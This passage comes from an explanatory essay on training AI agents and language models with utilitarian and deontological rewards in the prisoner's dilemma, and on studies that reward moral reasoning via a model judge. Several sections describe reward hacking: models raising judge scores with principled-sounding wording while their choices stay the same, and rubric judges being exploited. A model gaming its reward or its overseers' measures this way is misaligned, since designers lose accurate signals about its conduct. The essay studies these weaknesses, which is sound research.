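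The condition also depends on the payoffs. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, a lone defector earns 5 points instead of 4. Punishing then lowers the total from 5 to 2, and winning the opponent's cooperation raises it only from 5 to 6. The right side of the condition becomes 3, so at γ = 0.9 the punishment needs more than a one-in-three chance of working.

A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift shows how much a single punishment can achieve. This opponent repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 4 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If it is defecting on a cooperator, it earns 4 and keeps defecting. If the agent defects once, it earns 1 and switches to cooperation, then continues as long as the agent cooperates. These are the totals over five rounds:

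| Agent's strategy | Agent's points | Opponent's points | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The utilitarian criterion favors punishment here, and following it would also protect the agent. A one-step learner would never discover this, so the fault in this case lies in the training, not the criterion. The same small model can be trained for the longer term. Garcia Segura and colleagues wrote their own version of PPO to do this, noting that the standard one in their software library could handle only separate, one-step decisions.

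Taking later rounds into account doesn't by itself prevent exploitation, however. The sum-trained agents in Trust-and-Split learned from ten-round games with a discount factor of 0.96, and selfish agents still exploited them. The sum-trained agents had trained only against themselves, with both players rewarded for the combined score, so they probably had little chance to learn that punishing a selfish opponent could change its behavior. A useful experiment would reward agents for the combined score while training them against opponents that defect until punished, and then test them against unfamiliar selfish agents.

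Some of the weakness would remain even with ideal training. If an opponent will never change, *q* is zero, and a utilitarian agent should keep cooperating while the opponent takes all the points. This gives a selfish opponent a reason to seem stubborn. At γ = 0.9, the opponent gets 30 points from permanent mutual cooperation, about 31.9 from enduring three rounds of punishment and then exploiting the agent forever, and about 29.7 if it has to endure four rounds first.

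The agent can therefore deter this opponent only if it is prepared to punish for at least four rounds. But each failed punishment is evidence that the next one will fail too, so an agent that recalculates every round may give up early. A utilitarian designer could justify committing the agent to a longer punishment in advance, since the threat may prevent defection and so raise total welfare. The agent would then have to carry out the threat even when its estimate of future welfare favored giving up.

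## How can the rule against betrayal be obeyed while cooperation fails?

The rule against betrayal lets an agent retaliate against an opponent that defects, which the utilitarian reward discourages. But it doesn't require the agent to try to restore cooperation afterwards. An agent can therefore earn the highest possible deontological reward, zero, in every round of a game that goes badly for both players. Tennant and colleagues warned more generally in their 2023 study that blind compliance with a norm can have bad consequences if the norm is too narrow.

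### Defecting forever with a perfect score

If two agents that follow the rule have just defected on each other, neither has a cooperator to betray, so both can defect again without penalty. Doing so leaves them in the same position, so they can continue indefinitely without breaking the rule. Together they earn 2 points a round instead of the 6 they would earn by cooperating.

The rule allows this outcome without favoring it. After a defection both moves earn zero, so the result depends on how likely each agent is to cooperate anyway. Call that probability *f*, for forgiveness. If *f* is zero, the two agents never escape. If it is higher, one of them eventually cooperates, and the rule then requires the other to cooperate in the next round. From then on at least one of them cooperates in every round, until both do. Starting from mutual defection, this takes an average of

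(3 − 2*f*) / (*f*(2 − *f*))

rounds, which is 2.7 rounds at *f* = 0.5 and about 15 at *f* = 0.1.

Adding the agent's own points to the reward makes the problem worse, because it should push *f* to zero in a one-step learner. A stricter norm could have the same effect. Tennant and colleagues suggested studying agents whose norm is to punish defectors by defecting. An agent that followed both this norm and the rule against betrayal would have to play tit-for-tat. Two such agents would have to keep defecting after a mutual defection, which the original rule only permits.

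Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and try to return to mutual cooperation after it breaks down. The rule against betrayal allows all three behaviors but requires none of them. It doesn't cover the opening move of a real game, because the opponent has no previous move to judge.

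### Provoking the opponent

An agent could also escape the rule by making its opponent defect. This takes two betrayals against tit-for-tat. Suppose both players have been cooperating and the agent switches to constant defection. It is penalized in the first round because tit-for-tat cooperated in the round before. Tit-for-tat cooperates in that first round too, copying the agent's earlier cooperation, so the agent is penalized again in the second. After that, tit-for-tat is defecting and the agent can defect without penalty.

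This never pays under the published payoffs:

| Reward in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only, keep cooperating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule only, switch to defection | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Blended, keep cooperating | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blended, switch to defection | 1 | −2 | 1 |

An agent rewarded only for following the rule gets the maximum reward by cooperating, so it has nothing to gain by defecting. With the blended reward, the agent ends up in mutual defection, which gives each player a lower payoff than mutual cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma.

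Provoking the opponent can also be worthwhile in other games. In Defective Coordination, two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn 4. An agent with the blended reward that switches to defection against tit-for-tat gets −3 in the first round, 1 in the second and 4 in every later round. If it kept cooperating, it would get 1 a round. Its total is higher with switching by the end of the fourth round. In a game with no fixed end, switching is worthwhile at any discount factor above two thirds. Tit-for-tat benefits too, so in this game breaking the rule twice leaves both players better off than obeying it.

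A one-step learner couldn't discover this plan. The closest behavior in the experiments was in the 2024 population study, where the deontological agents tended to avoid the rule by choosing partners that defected.

### Cooperating once to gain protection

Because the rule depends on only one previous move, an opponent can cooperate once and then defect while the agent is bound to cooperate. Suppose it alternates between the two moves. These are the average points per round:

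| Agent's strategy | Agent | Opponent | Does the agent break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3.5 | Never |
| Copy the opponent's last move | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Always defect | 2.5 | 0.5 | Every second round |

The alternating opponent exploits an agent that always cooperates, but not one that retaliates when it can. The copying agent plays the opponent's previous move, so it cooperates when the opponent defects and defects when the opponent cooperates. The two take turns defecting and earn a combined 4 points a round.

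Whether the trick is worth trying therefore depends on *f*, the same probability that determines whether two agents can escape mutual defection. By cooperating, the opponent gives up 1 point and raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round from *f* to 1. The agent's cooperation is worth 3 points to the opponent, so an opponent that values later rounds fully should cooperate whenever

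3(1 − *f*) > 1

or, in other words, whenever *f* is below two thirds. This table shows both effects of *f*. An opponent that always cooperates would earn 3 points a round in every row.

| Chance of cooperating after a defection (*f*) | Average rounds for two such agents to escape mutual defection | Opponent's points if it always defects | Opponent's points if it alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They never escape | 1 | 2 |
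| 0.1 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 2.15 |
| 1/3 | 4.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

If the agent is less forgiving, with *f* below two thirds, the opponent does better to cooperate steadily than to alternate. If *f* is above two thirds, the opponent does better to defect every time, and at exactly two thirds alternating ties for best. An agent with *f* at about one third would recover from mutual defection fairly quickly and still give a patient opponent a reason to cooperate.

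The deontological reward can't teach the value of forgiveness, and adding a bonus for forgiveness wouldn't help a one-step learner. If cooperating after a defection earned even slightly more than defecting, the learner's best policy would be to cooperate after every defection.

The one-move memory is a bigger weakness when some rounds matter more than others. Suppose every second round is worth ten times the usual points, and an opponent defects in these large rounds but cooperates in the small ones. An agent that copies its opponent's last move then cooperates in each large round and retaliates only in the small ones. Over two rounds, the opponent earns 40 points and the agent earns 4, whereas each would earn 33 if both always cooperated. The opponent gains from this whenever the large rounds are worth more than three times the small ones.

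In Tennant and colleagues' population game, two dishonest agents could in principle cooperate with each other and then both defect on an agent that follows the rule. Nobody has reported agents learning to do this.

A longer memory would help against alternating opponents. For example, the rule could protect only opponents who had cooperated in both of the last two rounds. But a player who defected once by accident would then lose protection for two rounds instead of one, which would give retaliation more time to spread.

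### What the trained models did

None of the published experiments shows two rule-following agents stuck in permanent mutual defection. The table-based deontological agents of 2023 cooperated even with constant defectors (in effect, their *f* was 1), so they avoided deadlock but were completely exploitable.

The language model tended to cooperate during training, but in later tests by Tennant and colleagues it mostly defected after a defection, which implies that *f* was below one half. This would make the model harder to exploit, but if *f* were close to zero, two copies of it could take a long time to recover from mutual defection.

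The tests couldn't reveal this failure, because a random opponent cooperates half the time whatever the model does, so the model always gets another chance to cooperate. Playing two copies of the trained model against each other, starting from mutual defection, would be a more demanding test and would need no further training.

### Is a penalty a duty?

So far the agent has obeyed the rule, but a penalty of 3 points may not express the rule properly. Someone who has a duty not to betray people doesn't normally think of betrayal as acceptable whenever the gain outweighs a penalty.

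*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) explains the difference using two families of moral concepts. Good and bad come in degrees and have a neutral point between them, while right and wrong don't, since an action can't be slightly forbidden. A reward is a number, so it can represent how bad an action is, but not that the action is wrong. For example, the deontological reward gives zero both for cooperating with a cooperator, which is required, and for defecting on a defector, which is merely permitted.

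Knoks and Slavkovik suggest judging actions by the policy they belong to instead. If a reward function represents morality, an action is right when it is part of a policy that earns the most moral reward. Judged this way, the rule works better than it appears to from the reward values alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can reliably carry out its choices never earns the maximum moral reward by betraying a cooperator, so betrayal is wrong whether ξ is 3 or 300.

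That reading depends on keeping the moral reward separate. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize an earlier project in which Pac-Man learned a supposedly ethical policy of not eating ghosts from rewards that mixed game points with moral penalties. They argue that this mixture represents neither morality nor self-interest, so it gives no principled basis for calling the agent's behavior moral. The same objection applies to the language-model experiment's blended reward, which makes betrayal the best one-step policy if ξ is small enough.

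A moral reason can be outweighed and still be a moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of a person who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The promise still counts for something, which is why an apology seems appropriate, but the child's life counts for more. In this example another moral reason outweighs the promise, whereas in the blended reward the penalty for betrayal is weighed against the agent's own profit.

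### Betraying now to betray less later

Even when its reward includes no game points, an agent that minimizes its total penalties can have a reason to break the rule. Suppose an agent makes a random move 5% of the time, as agents did in the 2024 population study, and so defects by accident in 2.5% of rounds. Its partner keeps cooperating after an isolated defection but defects forever after two in a row. With that study's discount factor of 0.99, the agent can expect its accidental betrayals to add up to about 2.4 full penalties over the rest of the game. If it deliberately betrays its partner twice in a row, it incurs about two penalties and then almost none, because the partner never cooperates again.

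The agent therefore gets more moral reward by destroying the relationship. Raising ξ doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for accidental and deliberate betrayals in the same proportion. This case is constructed, and none of the experiments tested it, but it follows directly from treating violations as a quantity to minimize.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objected to treating rights as a matter of minimizing violations. That goal would seem to justify punishing an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many others. Nozick held that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations. He based this on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means.

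The view forbids one betrayal even when it would prevent two, which seems odd if betrayal is so objectionable. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and Samuel Scheffler pressed the objection in the 1980s. Defenders of side constraints can reply that a duty governs how a person treats whoever they are dealing with, and that betraying one person to reduce the total number of betrayals uses that person as a tool. This reply is less convincing when the numbers are very large, and Nozick left open whether a constraint may be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

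The deontological reward counts only the agent's own betrayals, so it never gives the agent a reason to betray one player in order to stop two others from betraying someone. It could still give the agent a reason to betray now in order to avoid more betrayals of its own later, but one-step learning removes that reason because it gives no weight to future penalties. A one-step learner trained on the rule alone is therefore closer to Nozick's view than a more farsighted agent would be, although ignoring future rewards also keeps it from learning to rebuild cooperation.

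### Blocking the forbidden move

An engineer can build a side constraint more directly by removing the forbidden move from the agent's options. Tennant and colleagues describe one such system in *Hybrid Approaches*. A supervising program checks the agent's possible actions against norms written in formal logic and returns only those that comply. If no action complies fully, it can return a less strict set of permissible actions. The program runs during training and after release.

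Engineers also call this kind of filter a shield. In the dilemma, it would block defection after the opponent cooperated and allow either move after the opponent defected. The agent then couldn't betray its opponent, whatever the payoff, and nobody would have to choose ξ. It also couldn't provoke a tit-for-tat opponent by defecting during a period of cooperation, or betray its opponent now to avoid accidents later.

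But a shield enforces the rule exactly as written. Two shielded agents could still defect on each other forever, and an opponent could still cooperate in a low-stakes round to protect itself in a high-stakes one.

A shield might also hide undesirable behavior, the same risk that led Tennant and colleagues not to restrict their language model to legal answers. While the shield is on, a model that would betray a cooperator at every opportunity looks identical to one that never would. If the shield is also on during training, the model never makes the forbidden move and is never penalized for it, so it may learn nothing about why it should cooperate. Removing the shield could then bring the betrayals back.

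Several rules can also combine to forbid every action. To protect the agent, a designer might add a second rule that forbids cooperating with anyone who has defected in the last two rounds. If the opponent defects and then cooperates, the first rule forbids defecting and the second forbids cooperating. The supervisor then has to fall back on its less strict set, and someone has to decide in advance which rule can be broken. Ranking the rules in strict order would resolve the conflict, but *Hybrid Approaches* points out that people may disagree about the order.

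Finally, a shield has to recognize a forbidden action before it happens. This is trivial when the only legal answers are "action1" and "action2". In a negotiation in ordinary language, the agent could betray someone with a misleading sentence or by leaving something out, so the shield would have to judge the meaning of each message.

### Rules, habits and revisions

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) argues that hard rules are brittle when situations are ambiguous or changing, and that they don't cultivate lasting habits. It also argues that single rewards hide conflicts between values and encourage agents to game the measure. The deontological reward is open to both criticisms because it is a fixed rule expressed as a single number.

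They would judge an agent by its dispositions, meaning habits that persist when its partners or incentives change. By that standard the language model did only moderately well, because it still avoided betrayal in the later tests but lost its broader preference for cooperation.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a system that begins with a "Deontic Guard", a hard filter for non-negotiable safety constraints. A second component then chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on collective welfare, depending on the context. In the dilemma, the guard would block betrayal and the second component would decide what to do after a defection. If it always chose the welfare policy, the agent would escape mutual defection but would also keep cooperating with an opponent that always defects. The component would have to learn when forgiveness is worthwhile, which is the hardest part of the problem.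 Ghasemi and Crowley present the system as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Someone also has to write the guard's rule, so it can be as brittle as the rules they criticize.

This criticism undervalues how easily people can inspect simple rules. *Hybrid Approaches* notes that clear rules make it easier for regulators to oversee a system and impose penalties. Anyone with a record of the moves can count violations of the rule against betrayal. A designer can also see from the rule's one-line formula, before training anything, that it permits mutual defection. To find a similar gap in a reward model learned from human ratings, the designer would have to search through the model's behavior.

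An auditor who counted only violations would give a perfect score to two agents that never cooperate. *Hybrid Approaches* recommends also measuring outcomes that the reward doesn't include. Here the players' combined points would reveal the problem, since the two agents would earn 2 points a round out of a possible 6.

The designer could then revise the rule, for example by also forbidding defection after a round in which both players defected. Two agents that followed the revised rule would return to mutual cooperation immediately. Against a constant defector, an agent that retaliated whenever the rule allowed would have to cooperate every second round. It would average 0.5 points a round instead of 1, and the defector would average 2.5. The defector could still earn more, 3 points a round, by cooperating steadily, so the revision would not reward a patient opponent for defecting. Two agents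 could still take turns retaliating after a single defection, and preventing that would need another revision.

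## Does the method work in larger models, and does it help to reward reasoning?

A model can learn from a penalty for betrayal only if it sometimes betrays. Some models larger than the one Tennant and colleagues trained already cooperate nearly all the time, so the penalty almost never applies to them. Researchers have responded by rewarding the reasons a model gives, either alongside its moves or instead of them.

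### A penalty with almost nothing to punish

Singh trained three larger models against tit-for-tat: the 27-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Besides a purely selfish version, each model had two moral ones:

action version = game reward + 0.5 × action term

reasoning version = game reward + 0.5 × judge's score

The action term is a deontological reward that depends on the model's move. The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores the model's written reasoning from 0 to 4. Singh calls the action version "Tennant", but it blends moral and selfish reward, so it differs from both of the pure moral rewards in the 2025 experiment. None of the runs used a utilitarian reward.

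Before any training, the 27B model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds. In one set of runs, the action term applied to only 10 of 3,040 sampled answers (0.3%). Training updated the model's weights after every 32 answers, for a total of 95 updates. At least 85 of these included no moral signal, so for those updates the action version was identical to selfish training.

The published count is hard to interpret. The model cooperated 97.6% of the time in that run, which implies about 73 defections if each answer was one move. Against an opponent that copies cooperation, most of those defections should have been betrayals, yet the penalty was applied only 10 times. The table also counts answers with a positive action reward, which is strange for a penalty. The penalty was clearly rare, but the table doesn't make clear exactly what triggered it.

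Cooperation after moral training was 97.6% in the action version and 98.3% in the reasoning version, compared with about 95.5% after training on random rewards, so the moral rewards had little room to raise it. This is fine if the goal is good behavior in this game, since a model that already cooperates needs no correction, but it is a problem if the game is supposed to teach a value that the model will use elsewhere.

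### Not every large model cooperates

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found similar behavior in the Gemma family. A Gemma model cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round, while Phi cooperated only 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

Affonso (2026) found even larger differences in a survey of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation was easier to predict from the company that trained it than from its size. Larger models from the same company often cooperated more, but OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next.

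How often a model cooperates after its opponent has cooperated shows how much work a betrayal penalty would have. The last column here is 100% minus the first:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Would incur the penalty after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 27.8% |
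| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 97.9% |

Even Claude Opus 4.6 would sometimes incur the penalty, since it betrays a cooperator in about two of every 32 answers. These figures pool several games and many kinds of opponent, while Singh's model played only tit-for-tat. The sparse reward in Singh's runs may therefore be due as much to the training game as to the size of the model.

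Models might betray their opponents more often if they were told which round was the last. Affonso told the models that most games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, also found that reasoning models ranged from steady cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. The rule forbids defecting in round ten against an opponent that cooperated in round nine, so the penalty would apply far more often if the last round were announced. Announcing it would also help distinguish models that cooperate on principle from models that cooperate to avoid retaliation.

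### What a random reward can rule out

Singh mainly wanted to know whether trained models would keep choosing ethically when instructions in the prompt told them not to. Both moral rewards made the 27B model much more resistant to such instructions. To check whether any training would have this effect, Singh also trained the 27B model on random rewards between 0 and 4. One random-reward run included hostile instructions in a quarter of its episodes, as the moral runs did, and the other included none. Neither run made the model noticeably more resistant than it had been before training.

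The random reward is a good control for the reasoning reward. Its numbers had the same range as the judge's scores and arrived just as often, so updating the model can't by itself explain the improvement. But a random reward pushes the model in no consistent direction, and almost any consistent reward would change it more. The control therefore shows that the judge's scores contained something useful, but not that their moral content was what helped. A judge that scored only clarity would be a better comparison. Singh acknowledges that the model may have partly absorbed the judge's habits.

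The random-reward control provides weaker evidence about the action reward, because the action reward was rarely given, while the random reward changed with every answer. Singh therefore makes the strong claim only for the reasoning reward. Testing the action reward would require an equally rare reward for something morally neutral.

The action version's result is also more puzzling. Singh compared each trained model's internal activity with the original's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.98 after random training, 0.82 after reasoning training and 0.83 after action training, so ten rare events apparently changed the model about as much as thousands of judged answers. Singh suggests that rare rewards can matter if they all push in the same direction. Rescaling could also have magnified them, because it exaggerates an unusual score when nearly every answer earns the same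 points. But it would also magnify the rewards for a selfish model's occasional defections, and selfish training did not produce the side effect described next.

### Worse answers to moral questions

The side effect was the drop in moral judgment accuracy mentioned earlier. The test, ETHICS, asks whether an action is wrong or an excuse reasonable, and Singh used 200 of its questions. These are the results for the 27B model:

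| Training | First set of runs | Five repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Selfish reward | 77.5% | Not included |
| Random reward | Not included | 78.0% and 78.1% |
| Selfish reward plus action term | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| Selfish reward plus judged reasoning | 66.5% | 67.9% |

The fall of about 11 points occurred with both moral rewards and neither of the others. The model's answers were still readable, so its judgments had changed rather than its format. The totals don't show whether it had become too strict, calling harmless actions wrong, or had begun to excuse bad ones, and these problems would need different remedies.

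The smaller models did not lose accuracy. The 9B model's accuracy rose from 81% to about 83%, and Llama's stayed near 63%. The models' choices in 30 short moral stories do not clearly favor either reward. Singh writes that the reasoning version made the most ethical choices across models, but the published scores show this only at 27B. The untrained model did best at 9B, and the action version did best on Llama.

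### Three ways to please a judge

A judge can score an answer that no formula covers, but its score is only an estimate of what the designer wants. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training compares answers with one another, so a judge that overrates them all by the same amount does no harm. A bias toward something the model can change, such as length or tone, is dangerous. If the model can raise its score more easily that way than by improving the quality of its answers, training will push it to do that instead.

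The judge may also give nearly every answer the same score. The model then has little reason to prefer one answer over another, and small differences in style can decide which one training reinforces. This is a real risk with moral reasoning, because language models already sound principled. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models by the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. They placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where people appeal to abstract principles. (The Singh on that project is a different person.)

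Singh treats variation in the judge's scores as evidence of a useful signal, and reports that variation across training episodes rose from 0.04 in the 9B model to 0.05 in the 27B model. If each episode's figure is an average of 32 scores between 0 and 1, random scores would also produce a variation of about 0.05. It would be better to measure how much scores differ between answers to the same prompt, and whether higher-scored answers contain better choices.

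A model can also raise its score from the judge by improving its moral language without changing its choice. With the payoffs from the 2025 experiment, defecting against a cooperating opponent earns 1 extra point. Because the judge's score counts for half, cooperating becomes the better answer for a one-step learner only if the judge marks defection down by more than 2 points, which is half its scale. Singh's judge checks whether the reasoning supports the action, but an argument for defecting can also pass that check when the model defects.

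A model that already cooperates can gain up to 2 points by writing reasons that the judge scores higher, without changing its moves. When it cooperates in more than 95% of rounds, those points are most of the additional moral reward it can get.

Kasat and colleagues found that some models gave high-minded reasons for choices that fit a lower stage of Kohlberg's theory of moral development, although reasons and choices matched fairly well overall. The measure is debatable, since Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. Still, rewarding a model only for its reasons would not make its choices match them.

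Finally, a model can drift toward the moral views of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Singh did not check its scores against human moral judgments, and a model that learned to agree with the judge would score as increasingly moral on the only measure used in training. Using a judge also gives up much of the transparency that Tennant and colleagues wanted from explicit rewards, because the judge's standard is partly hidden in its weights.

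### Does a better judge solve the problem?

In medicine and science, using a stronger model as the judge appears to help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy checklists for good answers. Another model decided which items each answer met, and three stronger models then checked those decisions.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores leveled off. In medical answers, the share of the judge's newly credited checklist items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Common errors included crediting an answer that met only half of a requirement or merely mentioned the right topic.

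Even the better judge did not make up for an incomplete checklist. Strong models using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but strong models without it preferred the original's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A moral checklist could fail in the same way if, for example, it rewarded a model for mentioning fairness, duty and the other player's interests but did not cover whether the model kept its word.

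### Training directly on moral scenarios

*MoralReason* describes a different design, with no game or opponent. Its dataset has 680 scenarios, each with two possible actions and no obvious right answer, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the correct answers for each theory.

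The reinforcement learning used only scenarios on which the theories disagreed, 119 for training and 50 for testing. Separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on each theory with GRPO. The reward had two parts:

| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Choosing the action assigned to the theory | 3 |
| Choosing the other action | −1 |
| Giving no clear decision | −3 |
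| Using the theory's keywords in the reasoning | 0.3 per keyword, up to 2 |

The cap on keywords keeps vocabulary from making up for a wrong choice. A wrong answer full of keywords earns 1 point, while a right answer with none earns 3. The reasoning version of Singh's reward doesn't guarantee that a right answer will score higher than a wrong one.

The keyword reward can still dominate training once the model has learned to choose correctly. If all four answers in a GRPO group make the same choice, they earn the same points for it, so only their keywords determine which answers training favors. This would happen in about two thirds of groups for a model that chooses correctly 90% of the time.

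On the 50 unseen scenarios, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Each score measures the model's agreement with one theory relative to the other two, not the percentage of correct choices. The formula converts the model's agreement with the three theories into shares that add up to 1, and a setting controls how much it exaggerates the differences. At the ordinary setting of 1, a model that always agreed with utilitarianism and never with the other theories would have a utilitarian score of only 0.576.

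The scores are also the best each model reached on the test scenarios at any point in training. The utilitarian model scored highest at the end of training, but the deontological model peaked halfway through and then declined. Training on virtue ethics, which the original model already favored, never improved its score.

*MoralReason* calls the test scenarios out-of-distribution because the model had not trained on them, but they came from the same dataset as the training scenarios and had labels from the same source. A shortcut learned in training might therefore also work on the test. In the wounded soldier example, the first option is to refuse to kill and the second, labeled utilitarian, is to kill. If most disagreements followed this pattern, a model could score well by choosing the second option, or the more drastic one, without weighing any consequences. Reversing the order of the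 options would show whether the model relied on their position, much as rearranging the payoff table exposed the small model's habits in the dilemma.

### A model that judges its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model without correct answers. They rewarded it for arguing well, in the hope that better arguments would lead to better judgments. The model trained on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program checked that the two duties in each dilemma conflicted, so that the model couldn't settle it with an easy compromise.

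For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments based on an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it chose a different argument the second time, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons received a higher reward, with an adjustment for length.

The effects on tests outside the training material were mixed:

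| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgments did not improve. It was still about as likely to side with whoever told the story, and it became more likely to accept a questionable premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

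Training made the model use "must" and "should" much more often, and words that introduce reasons or exceptions, such as "because" and "though", less often. The reward directly favored this style. Kantian terms became less common even when the model was arguing as a Kantian, so it was not simply repeating each theory's vocabulary. A list of forbidden keywords would therefore have missed the change.

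Before training, the judge agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it gave a clear preference between two human-written arguments. This level of agreement was not enough for the reward to improve moral judgment.

Prompting did better on some of these measures. With no training, four well-chosen examples reduced the original model's order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% and its siding with the narrator to 26.8%. They also raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29%, making the model's worst new tendency far worse. Each training setup ran only once, on one model size, although two variations produced the same split between consistency and judgment.

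### What a game offers that a story does not

The main advantage of the dilemma is that a program can check whether the agent defected on a cooperator, without a judge that persuasive wording could sway. The opponent can also respond, so a designer can test whether the agent forgives, retaliates or exploits trust over many rounds. A written scenario doesn't allow this because the model's stated choice has no consequences.

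A game also gives the agent something to gain by behaving badly. Kasat and colleagues found the smallest gaps between models' moral reasons and their choices in DeepSeek R1 and a version of Qwen3-235B. Backmann and colleagues ran repeated games in which moral choices lost points, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest morality scores of the nine models. The two studies used different measures, but a model whose choices match its principles when no payoffs are involved may still abandon those principles when payoffs favor something else.

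Scenarios separate moral theories better than the dilemma does. In the dilemma, constant cooperation satisfies both moral rewards, whereas *MoralReason* trained only on cases where the theories disagree, so one can tell which theory a model has learned. Scenarios also cover promises, medical decisions and war in ordinary language, where no payoff table exists. But somebody has to supply the right answers, and in *MoralReason* another language model did.

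A designer could combine the two in a negotiation written in ordinary language, with payoffs that a program can compute. The model would explain itself freely, but only its final move would earn a reward, so it would gain nothing directly from using moral vocabulary. Training could still change its explanations. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues kept their reward from acting directly on the model's private reasoning, but the reasoning still became about a third shorter and shared less wording with the answer that followed.
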